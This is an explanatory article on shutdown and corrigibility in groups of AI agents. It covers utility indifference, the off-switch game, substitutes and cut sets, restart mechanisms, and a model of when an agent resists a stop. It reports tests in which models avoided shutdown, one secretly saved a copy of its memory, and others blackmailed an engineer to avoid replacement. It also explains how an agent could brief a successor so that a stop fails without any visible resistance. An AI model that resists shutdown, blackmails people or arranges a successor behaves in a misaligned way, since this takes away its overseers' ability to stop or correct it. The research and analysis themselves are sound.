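# Shutdown and correction of AI groups whose agents can substitute for one another

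## How shutdown is analysed for a single agent

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. Its principal is the person or organisation entitled to halt it or change what it does. A stop is an order or act that halts an agent, and a correction changes what the agent does or aims at without halting it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it does not resist its principal's stops and corrections.

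In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In the 2010s, researchers began to study formally whether a machine would let people do this, and nearly all of that research concerns one agent, one principal and one switch. Agents now often work in groups, where one can pick up work that another has left, so a stop or a correction may fail even if no agent resists it. The theory for groups uses the definitions and main model from the single-agent case.

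### Why an agent might avoid a stop

An agent with a goal picks the actions that it expects to serve the goal best, and for most goals it can do more while it is running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent can therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown without having an instinct for survival.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses shutdown using utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. For almost any such function, a running agent can reach higher values than a halted one, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. It also has an incentive to resist correction. If its programmers give it the wrong goal by mistake, the agent judges the replacement of that goal only by the goal it already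 has, and so rates the change badly. Even if the agent knows what the programmers intended, that knowledge alone gives it no reason to let them fix the error.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that we can't conclude an agent is likely to avoid shutdown just because staying on is useful for one of its goals. The agent may have many goals, including respect for people's preferences, and staying on may not help with the whole set. To judge that, we would have to know what the goals are and how much the agent values each. This seems right, but an agent that values little besides finishing its task still has a reason to avoid a stop that would leave the task unfinished.

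The experimental evidence fits the conditional claim better than the sweeping one. Thorstad reviews a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them, partway through, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% in its o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Only unfinished mathematics problems were at stake in these tests, so they provide little evidence about disasters. They do show that a model told to finish a task may put it ahead of shutdown when its instructions don't make clear which takes priority, and that one model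 often did so even when told to allow the shutdown.

### What a corrigible agent has to do

Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It also does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the breakage. Finally, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop the system even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

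To make the problem tractable they shrink it to a shutdown button and look for a utility function that meets five criteria:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

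The obvious construction gives the agent its normal utility, *N*, while nobody has pressed the button, and a reward for shutting down, *S*, afterwards. If the reward is too small, the agent will pay to keep the button unpressed. If it is too large, the agent will pay to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm the programmers. A technique called utility indifference, due to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, removes both incentives by adding a balancing term *f* to the shutdown reward. For each first action *a*,

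*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*],

where E stands for the expected value. The agent then expects the same total whether or not the press comes, and it will not sacrifice any normal utility to change the odds.

The version that Soares and colleagues analyse does not ensure that an agent's successors will shut down. Adding *f* to *S* cancels out the expected value of *S*, so the agent ranks its first actions by *N* alone, as though nobody would ever press the button. Their example is an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If writing a safe-stop feature would reduce *N* by one unit, and omitting it would reduce *S* by a thousand units if the programmers pressed the button, the agent would omit it because *f* offsets the loss in *S*. When the programmers pressed the button, the original program would halt but the machines would keep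 moving.

The same cancellation rewards a kind of self-deception. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected value is 5. If it first builds a device that presses its own button on tails, it calculates an expected value of 10, because it counts only the cases where the button isn't pressed.

Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no known utility function met all five of their criteria for corrigibility. Nayebi (2026) still uses these criteria as the definition of corrigibility, and proves that agents whose objectives are strictly ranked by priority stay corrigible. The criterion about successors matters most for what follows because it is the only part of the early theory that covers agents other than the one with the shutdown button, though it covers only those that this agent creates.

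### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) changed what the agent knows rather than its reward for shutdown. The agent's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is. The human knows what a proposed action is worth to her but cannot simply write it down.

The agent moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off. Being switched off is worth 0, whether the human or the agent does it.

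Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. The difference of 3 is the harm she screens out. The human's decision tells the agent something it did not know, and the general result is a relative of the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. If π(*u*) is the probability that she permits an action worth *u*, the agent gains

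Δ = E[π(*u*) · *u*] − max(E[*u*], 0)

by waiting, compared with the better of its other two options. With a perfectly rational human Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the agent thinks that the action might help and might also harm.

This depends on the human's choice tracking the value of the action. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the best alternative. Real people fall somewhere between these two cases. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models this by having the human pick the right option only with a certain probability. If she is right nine times in ten, waiting in the example is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 6, which is still better than acting. But an agent that is 95% sure the action is good would do better to act.

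| What the agent believes about the action | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human right 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −10 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −10 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 8.05 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent waits only if the human is right at least as often as the agent's own best guess. If the possible loss is large enough, the agent waits even when the human is right less often, as the last row shows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so an off switch would make the ride more dangerous.

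Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive the exact condition under which an agent defers to the human in one standard version of the single-agent game. The agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A number β measures how error-prone the human is, with mistakes most likely when little is at stake. The agent is willing to defer exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). Doubling σ quadruples the range of means over which the agent defers, and doubling β halves it.

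A designer could add uncertainty until the agent always asks, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. The agent will also act without asking if asking loses too much value, as Freedman and Gleave (2022) pointed out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. In the first row of the table, this happens when the delay reduces the payoff by more than 3, even if the human never makes a mistake.

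### When the uncertainty is wrong, or the knowledge is split

The agent's uncertainty protects the human only if the agent is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where this protection fails. An action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the agent read the −50 as +54. The faulty agent thinks the action is worth either 2 or 54, and since both beat the alternatives, it takes the action whatever the human orders. The disaster occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the expected value by 2.5. That value could not have exceeded 2 even without the disaster, so the human would do better not to use the agent. Adding a shutdown option changes nothing, because the faulty agent sees no reason to obey a shutdown order. Hard-wiring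 obedience fixes the example, but only if the agent has no way to avoid the situations in which the switch works.

Carey argues that people most need an off switch when other assurances have failed, and that a switch that works only if the agent's model of human values has no serious errors fails along with them. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in an agent with no incentive to remove it. This is a strong objection to replacing the switch with the agent's uncertainty about human values, but a weaker objection to using both.

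Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the agent free of errors but drop the assumption that the human sees everything the agent sees. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the agent knows which of the two the deletion code suits. Running old-style code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Running new-style code is worth −5 on the old system, which it crashes, and +5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the agent always waits for her decision, the pair can average at most 1. If it runs old-style code without asking and waits only with new-style code, the average rises to 7/4. So in this example, an agent that shares the human's goal exactly, and faces a perfectly rational human, still does best by sometimes bypassing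 her.

Always deferring to the human remains optimal for the agent when the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. When the human knows only some of it, telling the human more, or the agent less, can make the agent defer less often, as Garber and colleagues show with constructed games. Better-informed oversight may still be worth having, but how often the agent defers is a poor measure of how good the oversight is.

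### What the single-agent picture takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the robot in their game could, at the extreme, represent all AI systems combined. This works only if the systems halt together, share one interest in the switch and change together. A single agent meets these conditions by definition, but they no longer hold once there is a substitute, another agent that can do all or part of the same task.

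The single-agent analysis assumes that the task ends when the agent is shut down. In the game, "off" is worth 0 because the action then does not happen. The human presses the switch to prevent the action, and an agent with its own goal would resist for the same reason. If a substitute carries on the task, pressing the switch no longer prevents the action, and the halted agent does not lose what the classic argument assumes it would.

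The single-agent models include no other party with a stake in the shutdown. The off-switch game has two players, and in the model of Soares and colleagues, only the programmers and the agent itself can affect whether the button is pressed. The criteria about preventing and causing a press concern the agent's own button. An agent could satisfy both and still have a reason to keep a second agent running, for instance because it needs that agent's work.

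In the 2015 model, correcting one agent corrects the whole system, because the mistaken goal exists only in that agent and the programmers can change it there. The criterion on successors extends the programmers' reach to whatever the agent later builds, but not to a peer that somebody else built and started. Such a peer can keep the old goal, or do more of the work that the corrected agent has cut back on.

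*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) argued that failures arising between systems are more complex than those of a single system and that safety researchers had largely overlooked them, but it did not discuss shutdown. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observed that the vast majority of safety research still dealt with one AI system, often with one human. More relevant to shutdown, it also suggested, speculatively, that agents that rely on one another might together acquire self-preservation as a sub-goal even if no single agent has it.

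Research on safe interruptibility, the property that interruptions during training do not change what an agent learns to do, also began with a single agent. Formal work on shutdown with several agents is recent. When Agrawal and colleagues set out to extend the off-switch game to several agents, they knew of only one earlier attempt, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop. Its results cover two special cases.

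## Stopping an agent and stopping its task

When stopping work in a group of agents, the principal has to decide whether the stop covers one agent, one task or the whole group. This is the scope of the stop, and a rule that only requires an off switch does not specify it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop* that with AI agents, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The likelihood of this depends on which other agents could do the halted agent's work.

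### Substitutes and complements

To say exactly when one agent is a substitute for another, let *v*(1) be the value that agent 1 would produce alone, *v*(2) the value that agent 2 would produce alone, and *v*(1, 2) the value they would produce together, with each doing whatever it can. Agent 1's marginal contribution is what it adds when agent 2 is already at work:

*v*(1, 2) − *v*(2).

Two agents are substitutes if agent 1's marginal contribution when agent 2 is already present is smaller than *v*(1), the value agent 1 produces alone. They are complements if it is larger. Agent 2 is a full substitute for agent 1 if this marginal contribution is zero, and a partial substitute if it is above zero but below *v*(1).

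Suppose a complete research report is worth 10. Two agents might each be able to write all of it, or the second might manage only a shorter version worth 6. They might instead be writing separate reports, or one might gather the data while the other writes the text, with neither half worth more than 2 by itself.

| Relation | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both | Value lost by halting agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
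| Full substitutes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 2 a partial substitute | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Unrelated | 10 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Complements | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

A principal can easily stop work on the report when the agents are complements, because halting either one removes most of the report's value. If they are full substitutes, halting only one doesn't reduce the value at all. Substitution can also work in only one direction. If agent 2 can write only the shorter version, halting agent 1 reduces the value by 4, but halting agent 2 has no effect on it because agent 1 can write the full report alone.

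These values describe what agents could do. A takeover happens when a substitute actually continues the halted agent's task. The substitute must learn that the work is unfinished, have the access to continue it, and have instructions or goals that lead it to do so. It can learn what is left from a shared task list. Agents can also pass information to one another, as OpenAI agents did on a message board during a July 2026 incident that Perez recounts.

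### Restarts, copies and sub-agents

A task can continue after a stop even if no other agent takes it over. In the simplest case, the stop does not last and the halted agent starts again. In a takeover, the halted agent stays halted, so a principal who checks only that agent will find that the order worked.

In ordinary software, a task can already continue after the program running it stops. *ReplicaSet*, a page of the Kubernetes documentation, describes an example. Kubernetes runs programs across many machines in units called pods. If a process inside a pod fails, a local helper restarts it on the same machine. If the whole pod disappears, a controller called a ReplicaSet creates a new one from a template, possibly on another machine.

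The new pod is a copy of the halted agent, and if it picks up that agent's task, it is a substitute. If the principal halted the agent because it was deleting the wrong files, a copy with the same instructions will probably delete them too, whereas a different agent might not. If she halted it because she no longer wants the task done, any substitute defeats the stop, however well it behaves.

An agent may have handed part of its work to a sub-agent before it was stopped. This differs from a takeover because the sub-agent is already working and carries on after the stop. Erlang/OTP's *OTP Design Principles*, a guide to a programming toolkit, describes the same problem in supervisors, which are programs that start other processes and restart them when they fail. A supervisor that gets too little time to shut down may terminate before it has ended its child processes. In Kubernetes, an administrator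 can choose this outcome by deleting a controller and leaving its pods running. A principal therefore needs to know which sub-agents the halted agent had started, as well as which other agents could take over its task.

### Cut sets

Reliability engineers call a set of parts a cut set if the system fails when all of them fail together. They usually look for cut sets in order to protect them. A principal who wants to end a task can instead look for a cut set of agents, because halting all of them together ends the task.

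Suppose a task has two steps. Agents 1 and 2 can each do the first step, and only agent 3 can do the second. Halting agent 3 ends the task, and so does halting agents 1 and 2 together. If only agent 1 is halted, the task continues, perhaps more slowly. Halting agents 1 and 3 also ends the task, but halting agent 1 is unnecessary. The minimal cut sets, which are the sets of agents that end the task when halted and include no unnecessary agent, are therefore {3} and {1, 2}.

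If a task needs all of its steps, the smallest cut set consists of all the agents that can do the step with the fewest capable agents. If 5, 2 and 8 agents can do the three steps of a task, the principal needs to halt only the two that can do the second step. The cut sets can change over time. If a fourth agent gains the tools for the second step in the small example, halting agent 3 alone no longer stops the task, and the minimal cut sets become {3, 4} and {1, 2}. Once the first step is finished, halting agents 1 and 2 no longer stops the task either, because the rest of it doesn't depend on them.

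In *ALLIANCE* (1998), the roboticist Lynne Parker described control software for teams of mobile robots in which each robot chooses its own tasks. She assumed that at least one robot can do each task, and that working robots make some progress and don't undo one another's work. She proved that under these conditions, a task stays undone only if every robot able to do it has failed, or if it depends on another task whose capable robots have all failed.

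Parker also defined a measure of redundancy, task coverage, and advised designers to keep it above one for every task. It counts capabilities rather than robots. In her main experiment, each of three robots had two methods for locating a chemical spill, which gives a coverage of six, but halting all three robots would have ended the search. A principal who reads such redundancy figures has to check whether they count agents or capabilities.

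### The odds of stopping every substitute

An attempt to stop an agent can fail, for instance because the order never arrives. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all *n* substitutes is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.77 for 5 agents and 0.36 for 20. On average, one of the 20 keeps running, and if the agents are full substitutes, one is enough to carry on the task. For a 95% chance of stopping all 20, each attempt would have to succeed with a probability of about 0.997.

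Failures often share a cause, which greatly changes the chance of stopping every agent. At one extreme, all orders go through a single channel that is the only source of failure, and the chance of stopping every agent stays at 0.95 however many there are. In an intermediate case, the channel is down 4% of the time and the remaining failures are independent, with each agent still stopping with probability 0.95 overall.

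| Number of full substitutes | Independent failures | Partly shared cause | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Shared failures make a complete stop more likely, but they leave more agents running when the stop is incomplete. If each of 20 agents has a 5% chance of failing to stop and the failures are independent, at least one agent keeps running 64% of the time, though usually only one or two do. If the failures have a single shared cause, all 20 keep running 5% of the time. The shared channel is better for the principal when one remaining agent can finish the task, but it may not be when the harm grows with the number of agents at work.

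Failures can also be negatively correlated, meaning that they happen together less often than they would by chance. If exactly one randomly chosen agent in a group of 20 failed to stop each time, each agent would still stop with probability 0.95, but the principal would never stop all of them. Something like this could happen if halting some agents prompted the rest to protect themselves, and then the figure of 0.36, which assumes independent failures, would be too optimistic.

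When a task has several steps, ordering more agents to halt than necessary can make the task more likely to end. In the three-agent example, a principal ends the task with probability 0.95 if she orders only agent 3 to halt, and with probability 0.90 if she orders only agents 1 and 2 to halt. If she orders all three to halt and failures to halt are independent, the probability rises to 0.995, because the task ends when every agent in either of the two minimal cut sets stops.

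### When replacement is faster than stopping

Now suppose a principal halts agents one at a time instead of all at once, with *s* seconds between halts, and a replacement starts work *r* seconds after each halt. If *r* is less than *s*, each replacement starts before the next halt, so at most one place is ever empty and the task continues no matter how long she keeps halting agents.

Somewhat slower replacement doesn't rescue her. To have all *n* places empty at the same moment, she must halt the last agent before the first replacement arrives, which requires

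*r* > (*n* − 1) · *s*.

If an operator halts one of five agents each minute, all five will be stopped at once only if each replacement takes more than four minutes to arrive. If replacements take two and a half minutes, two or three agents are at work at any time. Even if replacements take longer than four minutes, the work only pauses, because they soon start to arrive unless the operator also stops whatever is producing them.

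If the pool of agents is fixed and has no replacements, halting them one by one eventually stops them all, but the remaining agents can keep working on the task in the meantime. If there are twenty agents and the principal halts one a minute, the last has 19 minutes after the first halt to finish the task.

Automatic replacement can happen much faster than a person can intervene. Many Linux computers use a program called systemd to start and supervise background services. If an administrator has turned on restarts for a service, systemd waits 100 milliseconds by default before restarting it, according to its manual.

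Some systems delay further stops until replacements are ready. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* describes three pods on three machines and a rule, called a disruption budget, that at least two pods must be available. An administrator clears the first machine, and a controller starts a replacement for its pod. If she tries to clear the second machine before the replacement is ready, her command blocks. Later she clears part of the second machine, but the command blocks again until she adds capacity, because the cluster has no room for the next replacement. By default, she may also have to wait for a misbehaving program's pods to become healthy before she can move them. She can bypass the budget by directly deleting the program's controller or pods.

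Erlang/OTP limits how often a supervisor can restart its processes. By default, if a supervisor has to restart them more than once in five seconds, it ends all of them and then itself. The limit is meant to break a cycle in which a process keeps failing for the same reason, but a principal who halts processes quickly enough would trigger it too. The processes may still come back, because the supervisor one level up can start the whole group again. If two levels each allow ten restarts, a failing process may come back 100 times.

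### Takeover as a design goal

These mechanisms exist because the owner of a group usually wants its agents to take over one another's tasks. Parker designed ALLIANCE for work such as cleaning up toxic waste, which is dangerous for people and where robots often fail. She wanted a team to keep working when robots break down and when people add or remove them.

No central controller hands out the work. Each robot keeps a number, its motivation, for every task it can do. The number starts at zero and rises over time, and the robot begins the task when it passes a threshold. The number rises slowly while a teammate reports that it is doing the task, and quickly when nobody does. Parker calls this rate impatience. With a threshold of 100, a slow rate of 1 per second and a fast rate of 5, a robot would wait 100 seconds before taking over a teammate's task but only 20 before starting an unclaimed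 one. The number drops back to zero if the robot's sensors show that the task is no longer necessary, if the robot starts something else, or when a teammate first announces that it has begun the task.

Robots broadcast what they are doing at regular intervals. If one stays silent for longer than a set time, the others treat it as no longer functioning. A robot can also lose its task while it is still running and reporting. In Parker's example, a robot unloads boxes from a truck until dirt covers its camera. It keeps trying, but no boxes arrive, so a second robot takes over. The first then gives way under a matching rule, acquiescence, by which a robot yields a task it has held for long enough without finishing. A principal could set off the same sequence just by slowing the first robot down.

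Parker tested the software on three small robots, GREEN, BLUE and GOLD, which had to find two mock spills, carry them to a collection point and report progress from time to time. In one run, GREEN was moving the left spill, BLUE was moving the right one, and GOLD was reporting. Parker then removed BLUE. GOLD's motivation to move the right spill rose until it took over the job. With no robot free to report, GREEN and GOLD interrupted their carrying now and then to do it. The takeover therefore disrupted the timing of other tasks rather than the one BLUE had left.

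In another run, Parker obstructed GREEN's search for the spills, and BLUE took over with a less reliable search method because its side sensors had failed in earlier runs. These were demonstrations with three robots in one room, so they provide little evidence of how often takeover would succeed in larger teams. But the run in which a person deliberately removed BLUE is direct evidence that stopping an agent need not stop its task, since the team carried on as designed.

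The approach is still current in robotics. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) names ALLIANCE as a particularly relevant predecessor and adds to it a governed register of what each robot can do and explicit rules about trust between robots.

Software agents now work under similar arrangements. *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, which OpenAI built to run coding agents from a project's list of open issues. Most engineers supervising agents by hand could manage only three to five sessions at once. Symphony assigns an agent to every open issue and restarts the agent if it crashes or stalls. It keeps each issue's working files between runs, so a new run can continue from where the last one stopped. On some teams, the number of accepted code changes rose sixfold in three weeks. However, engineers can no longer steer an agent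 in the middle of a task, which makes it more important that they can stop one.

### Does a deliberate stop look like a breakdown?

ALLIANCE, a fault-tolerant system for robots, treats every deliberate stop as a breakdown. Telling the robots the reason for a stop would not change this, because nothing in their formula for motivation represents why a teammate fell silent. Other fault-tolerant systems may behave differently.

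Stopping an agent does not always stop its task. If an administrator stops a service with systemd's own stop command, systemd does not restart it, whatever the settings. If she kills the process some other way, whether it restarts depends on the settings. By default it does not, but a service set to "always" restarts even after a clean exit. The stop command works, whatever her reason for using it, because it goes through the program that would otherwise restart the service.

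Erlang/OTP has three restart settings for processes. A supervisor never restarts a temporary process. It restarts a transient one only after an abnormal end, so a process that exits with the reason "shutdown" stays down, as the claim predicts. But the default setting is permanent, and a supervisor restarts a permanent process whatever the reason for its exit. *Supervisor behaviour*, from the documentation of Elixir, a related language, describes the setting as controlling what counts as a successful termination, and under "temporary" even a crash counts as successful.

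Kubernetes distinguishes voluntary disruptions, such as clearing a machine for repair, from involuntary ones, such as hardware failure, and it can label a pod with the reason for its removal. Yet a ReplicaSet replaces pods that are "deleted or terminated for any reason". This is sensible because an administrator who clears a machine for repair wants its programs to keep running elsewhere, so most of her deliberate stops should lead to a takeover. The relevant distinction is whether she wants the work itself to end, which she indicates by lowering the number of pods or deleting the controller.

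| System | Somebody halts one worker directly | What ends the work |
|---|---|---|
| ALLIANCE, in Parker | A teammate takes over | Halting every robot able to do the task, or removing the need for it |
| systemd | No restart by default, but some settings bring the service back | systemd's own stop command |
| Erlang/OTP | A restart by default, whatever the reason | An order to the supervisor to end the process, or the shutdown of the supervisor |
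| Kubernetes ReplicaSet | A new copy, whatever the reason | Setting the number of pods to zero, or deleting the controller together with its pods |
| Symphony, in Kotliarskyi and colleagues | A restart if the agent has crashed or stalled | A change to the state of the issue |

A stop ends the task if it changes the record of work to be done, whether that record is in the supervisor, the controller or the list of issues. Giving a reason for the stop helps only if someone has written a rule that uses it. The change to the record also has to last. In Erlang, an operator can delete a process from a supervisor's list, but if the supervisor later restarts, it loads the original list and starts the process again.

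Symphony's specification follows this principle by requiring the system to stop an agent's run when a change in the issue's state means that nobody should be working on it. However, the coding agents themselves usually update the issues' states, so they can change the record that controls whether they are stopped. One issue can also lead to many others. An agent may turn a plan into a tree of tasks that Symphony schedules across other agents (InfoQ, 2026), and agents also file new issues when they notice something worth improving. If the principal closes the original issue, the agent working on it stops, but the issues that grew out of it stay open, and other agents can still pick them up.

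## Whether a ready substitute makes an agent accept being stopped

A substitute can defeat a stop by carrying on the task. It may also make the agent easier to halt, because the usual reason to resist shutdown is that nobody else will finish the work. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent wants the task done and does not mind who does it.
2. If the principal halts the agent, a substitute will probably finish the task in a way that the agent would count as success.
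3. The agent believes this.
4. Resisting costs the agent something, such as effort, delay or a breach of rules that it cares about.

If all four hold, the agent loses little by accepting the stop, and a reliable enough substitute leaves it with no reason to resist.

### The gain from resisting

Let *V* be the value that the agent puts on the finished task, *q* the chance that a substitute finishes it after a stop, *r* the chance that resistance works, and *c* the cost of resisting. Assume that the agent is sure to finish if it keeps running. By accepting the stop it can expect *qV*. By resisting it pays *c*, gets *V* with probability *r*, and otherwise falls back on the substitute and gets *qV*. The difference is

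*rV* + (1 − *r*)*qV* − *c* − *qV* = *r*(1 − *q*)*V* − *c*.

The table uses *V* = 100, *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 10. Its last column gives the chance that the task stays unfinished after the agent makes its better choice.

| Chance that a substitute finishes (*q*) | Gain from resisting | Agent's choice | Chance that the stop ends the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Resist | 50% |
| 0.5 | 15 | Resist | 25% |
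| 0.7 | 5 | Resist | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0 | Indifferent | 20% if it accepts |
| 0.9 | −5 | Accept | 10% |

A principal who wants the task to end does best in the first row, even though the agent there resists being stopped and succeeds half the time. In the last row, the agent does not resist, but the task nearly always gets done.

The agent accepts a stop when 1 − *q*, the chance that an accepted stop ends the task, is no more than *c*/(*rV*). Here *c*/(*rV*) is 0.2, so the agent accepts only stops with at most a 20% chance of ending the task. If resisting had no downside for the agent, it would accept only stops with no chance of ending the task.

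A principal who objects to the agent rather than the task doesn't have this problem. Someone who replaces an old model with a better one wants the work to continue, and the substitute does it and cooperates with her. If she wants the work to end, she would do better to lower *r*, the chance that resistance works, or raise *c*, the amount the agent loses by resisting. Even with no substitute, the gain from resisting falls to zero if resistance works only one time in ten, or if the agent loses 50 instead of 10 by resisting.

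She could also extend the stop to the substitute, but that would restore the agent's incentive to resist. If *q* is 0.9 and the wider stop reaches the substitute nine times in ten, the chance that the substitute finishes falls to 0.09, and the agent's gain from resisting rises from −5 to 35.5. An agent that has accepted every stop aimed at itself alone may therefore resist the first one that covers the group, and she could not have predicted this from its record.

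### Arranging a successor in advance

An agent that expects a stop can raise *q*, the chance that a substitute finishes its task, by briefing another agent or leaving notes where one will find them. Without a substitute, the agent's best response to a stop is to resist, which is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. With a substitute that finishes nine times in ten, accepting is worth 90. Having the substitute is therefore worth 50 to the agent if the stop comes, so at a one-in-five chance of a stop, the preparations are worth up to 10. Once it has prepared, the agent can obey the order at once, and a test for resistance when the order arrives would detect none.

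The criterion of Soares and colleagues on successors does not rule this out when the work goes to a peer that already exists.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a simulation, where an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to comply gracefully with a shutdown. When its operator told it to wind up its work, it first published a copy of its memory and asked readers to make copies too. When the operator told it to take the copy down, it removed the visible request but secretly saved another copy. This is one transcript from a search aimed at finding failures, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The agent also wrote about its own continuity rather than any unfinished task, which is not the motive the argument assumes.

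The formula also assumes that the agent is certain to finish. If it would finish with probability *p*, the gain becomes *r*(*p* − *q*)*V* − *c*. When the substitute is more likely to finish (*q* > *p*), the gain is negative even if *c* is zero. The agent should then prefer to be stopped or end its own run, as some agents did for the sake of their group in the July 2026 OpenAI incident.

### Where the premises can fail

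Each row of the next table starts from the case in which the agent accepts, with *q* = 0.9, and changes one thing.

| Change to the basic case | Gain from resisting |
|---|---|
| None | −5 |
| The agent values the substitute's result at half of *V* | 17.5 |
| The agent puts an extra value of 30 on doing the task itself | 10 |
| The agent sees a 40% chance that there is no substitute | 13 |

A substitute with different goals may finish something other than what the first agent wanted. If the substitute would work against the first agent's goals, the first agent has more reason to resist being stopped than if it had no substitute.

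The agent may also want to do the task itself. *Indexical* is the philosophers' word for a goal that counts as achieved only if the one who holds it achieves it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, gives the example of a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and gets no satisfaction from a friend's climb. A model trained to be helpful might likewise want to give the help itself, and a model that training has rewarded for its own correct answers might care about its own score. If *W* is the extra value that the agent puts on doing the task itself, or simply on continuing to run, the gain is

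*r*[(1 − *q*)*V* + *W*] − *c*.

With *W* = 30, this is still 5 even when the substitute is certain to finish, so no substitute would be reliable enough. An agent may also value another agent's continued running. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve one another.

Whether ending one conversation shuts down the agent depends on what the agent is. *How to Count AIs* argues that if all copies of a model share one set of goals, ending one conversation is not a shutdown the agent needs to avoid, because the other copies "live on" to pursue those goals. But if each conversation has its own goals, taken from what its user asked for, the other copies are not substitutes.

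In the formula, *q* is the agent's own estimate, which may differ from the true chance. A principal who promises a substitute that will finish nine times in ten must get the agent to believe her with a probability of at least 89%, or the agent will still gain by resisting.

### Tests with a replacement that shares the model's goals

Anthropic came close to testing the argument in 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. The model's system card, a report on its safety tests published that May, describes a simulation in which Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and it read emails saying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the replacement was more capable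 and shared its values. It did so more often when they implied that the replacement did not share its values.

An agent that only wanted its goals achieved should have preferred the more capable replacement. The rate changed in the direction the argument predicts, but the remaining 84% is far too high to fit the argument. At least one premise must have failed in most runs, or the model didn't reason this way at all.

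Anthropic built the scenario so that the model's only choices were blackmail and accepting replacement, so the figure does not mean that it would usually resort to blackmail. When Opus 4 had other means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, it strongly preferred them.

*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib 2025) describes the larger set of tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, which covered 16 models from several developers. Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs when it expected a replacement with different goals. Across five leading models, each from a different company, the rates ranged from 79% to 96%. Rates of misconduct stayed high in some versions where the model had no assigned goal and learned that a better-performing system with the same goals would replace it. Without a threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. The May and June tests used different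 set-ups, so the gap between 84% and 96% does not measure how much shared goals matter to the model.

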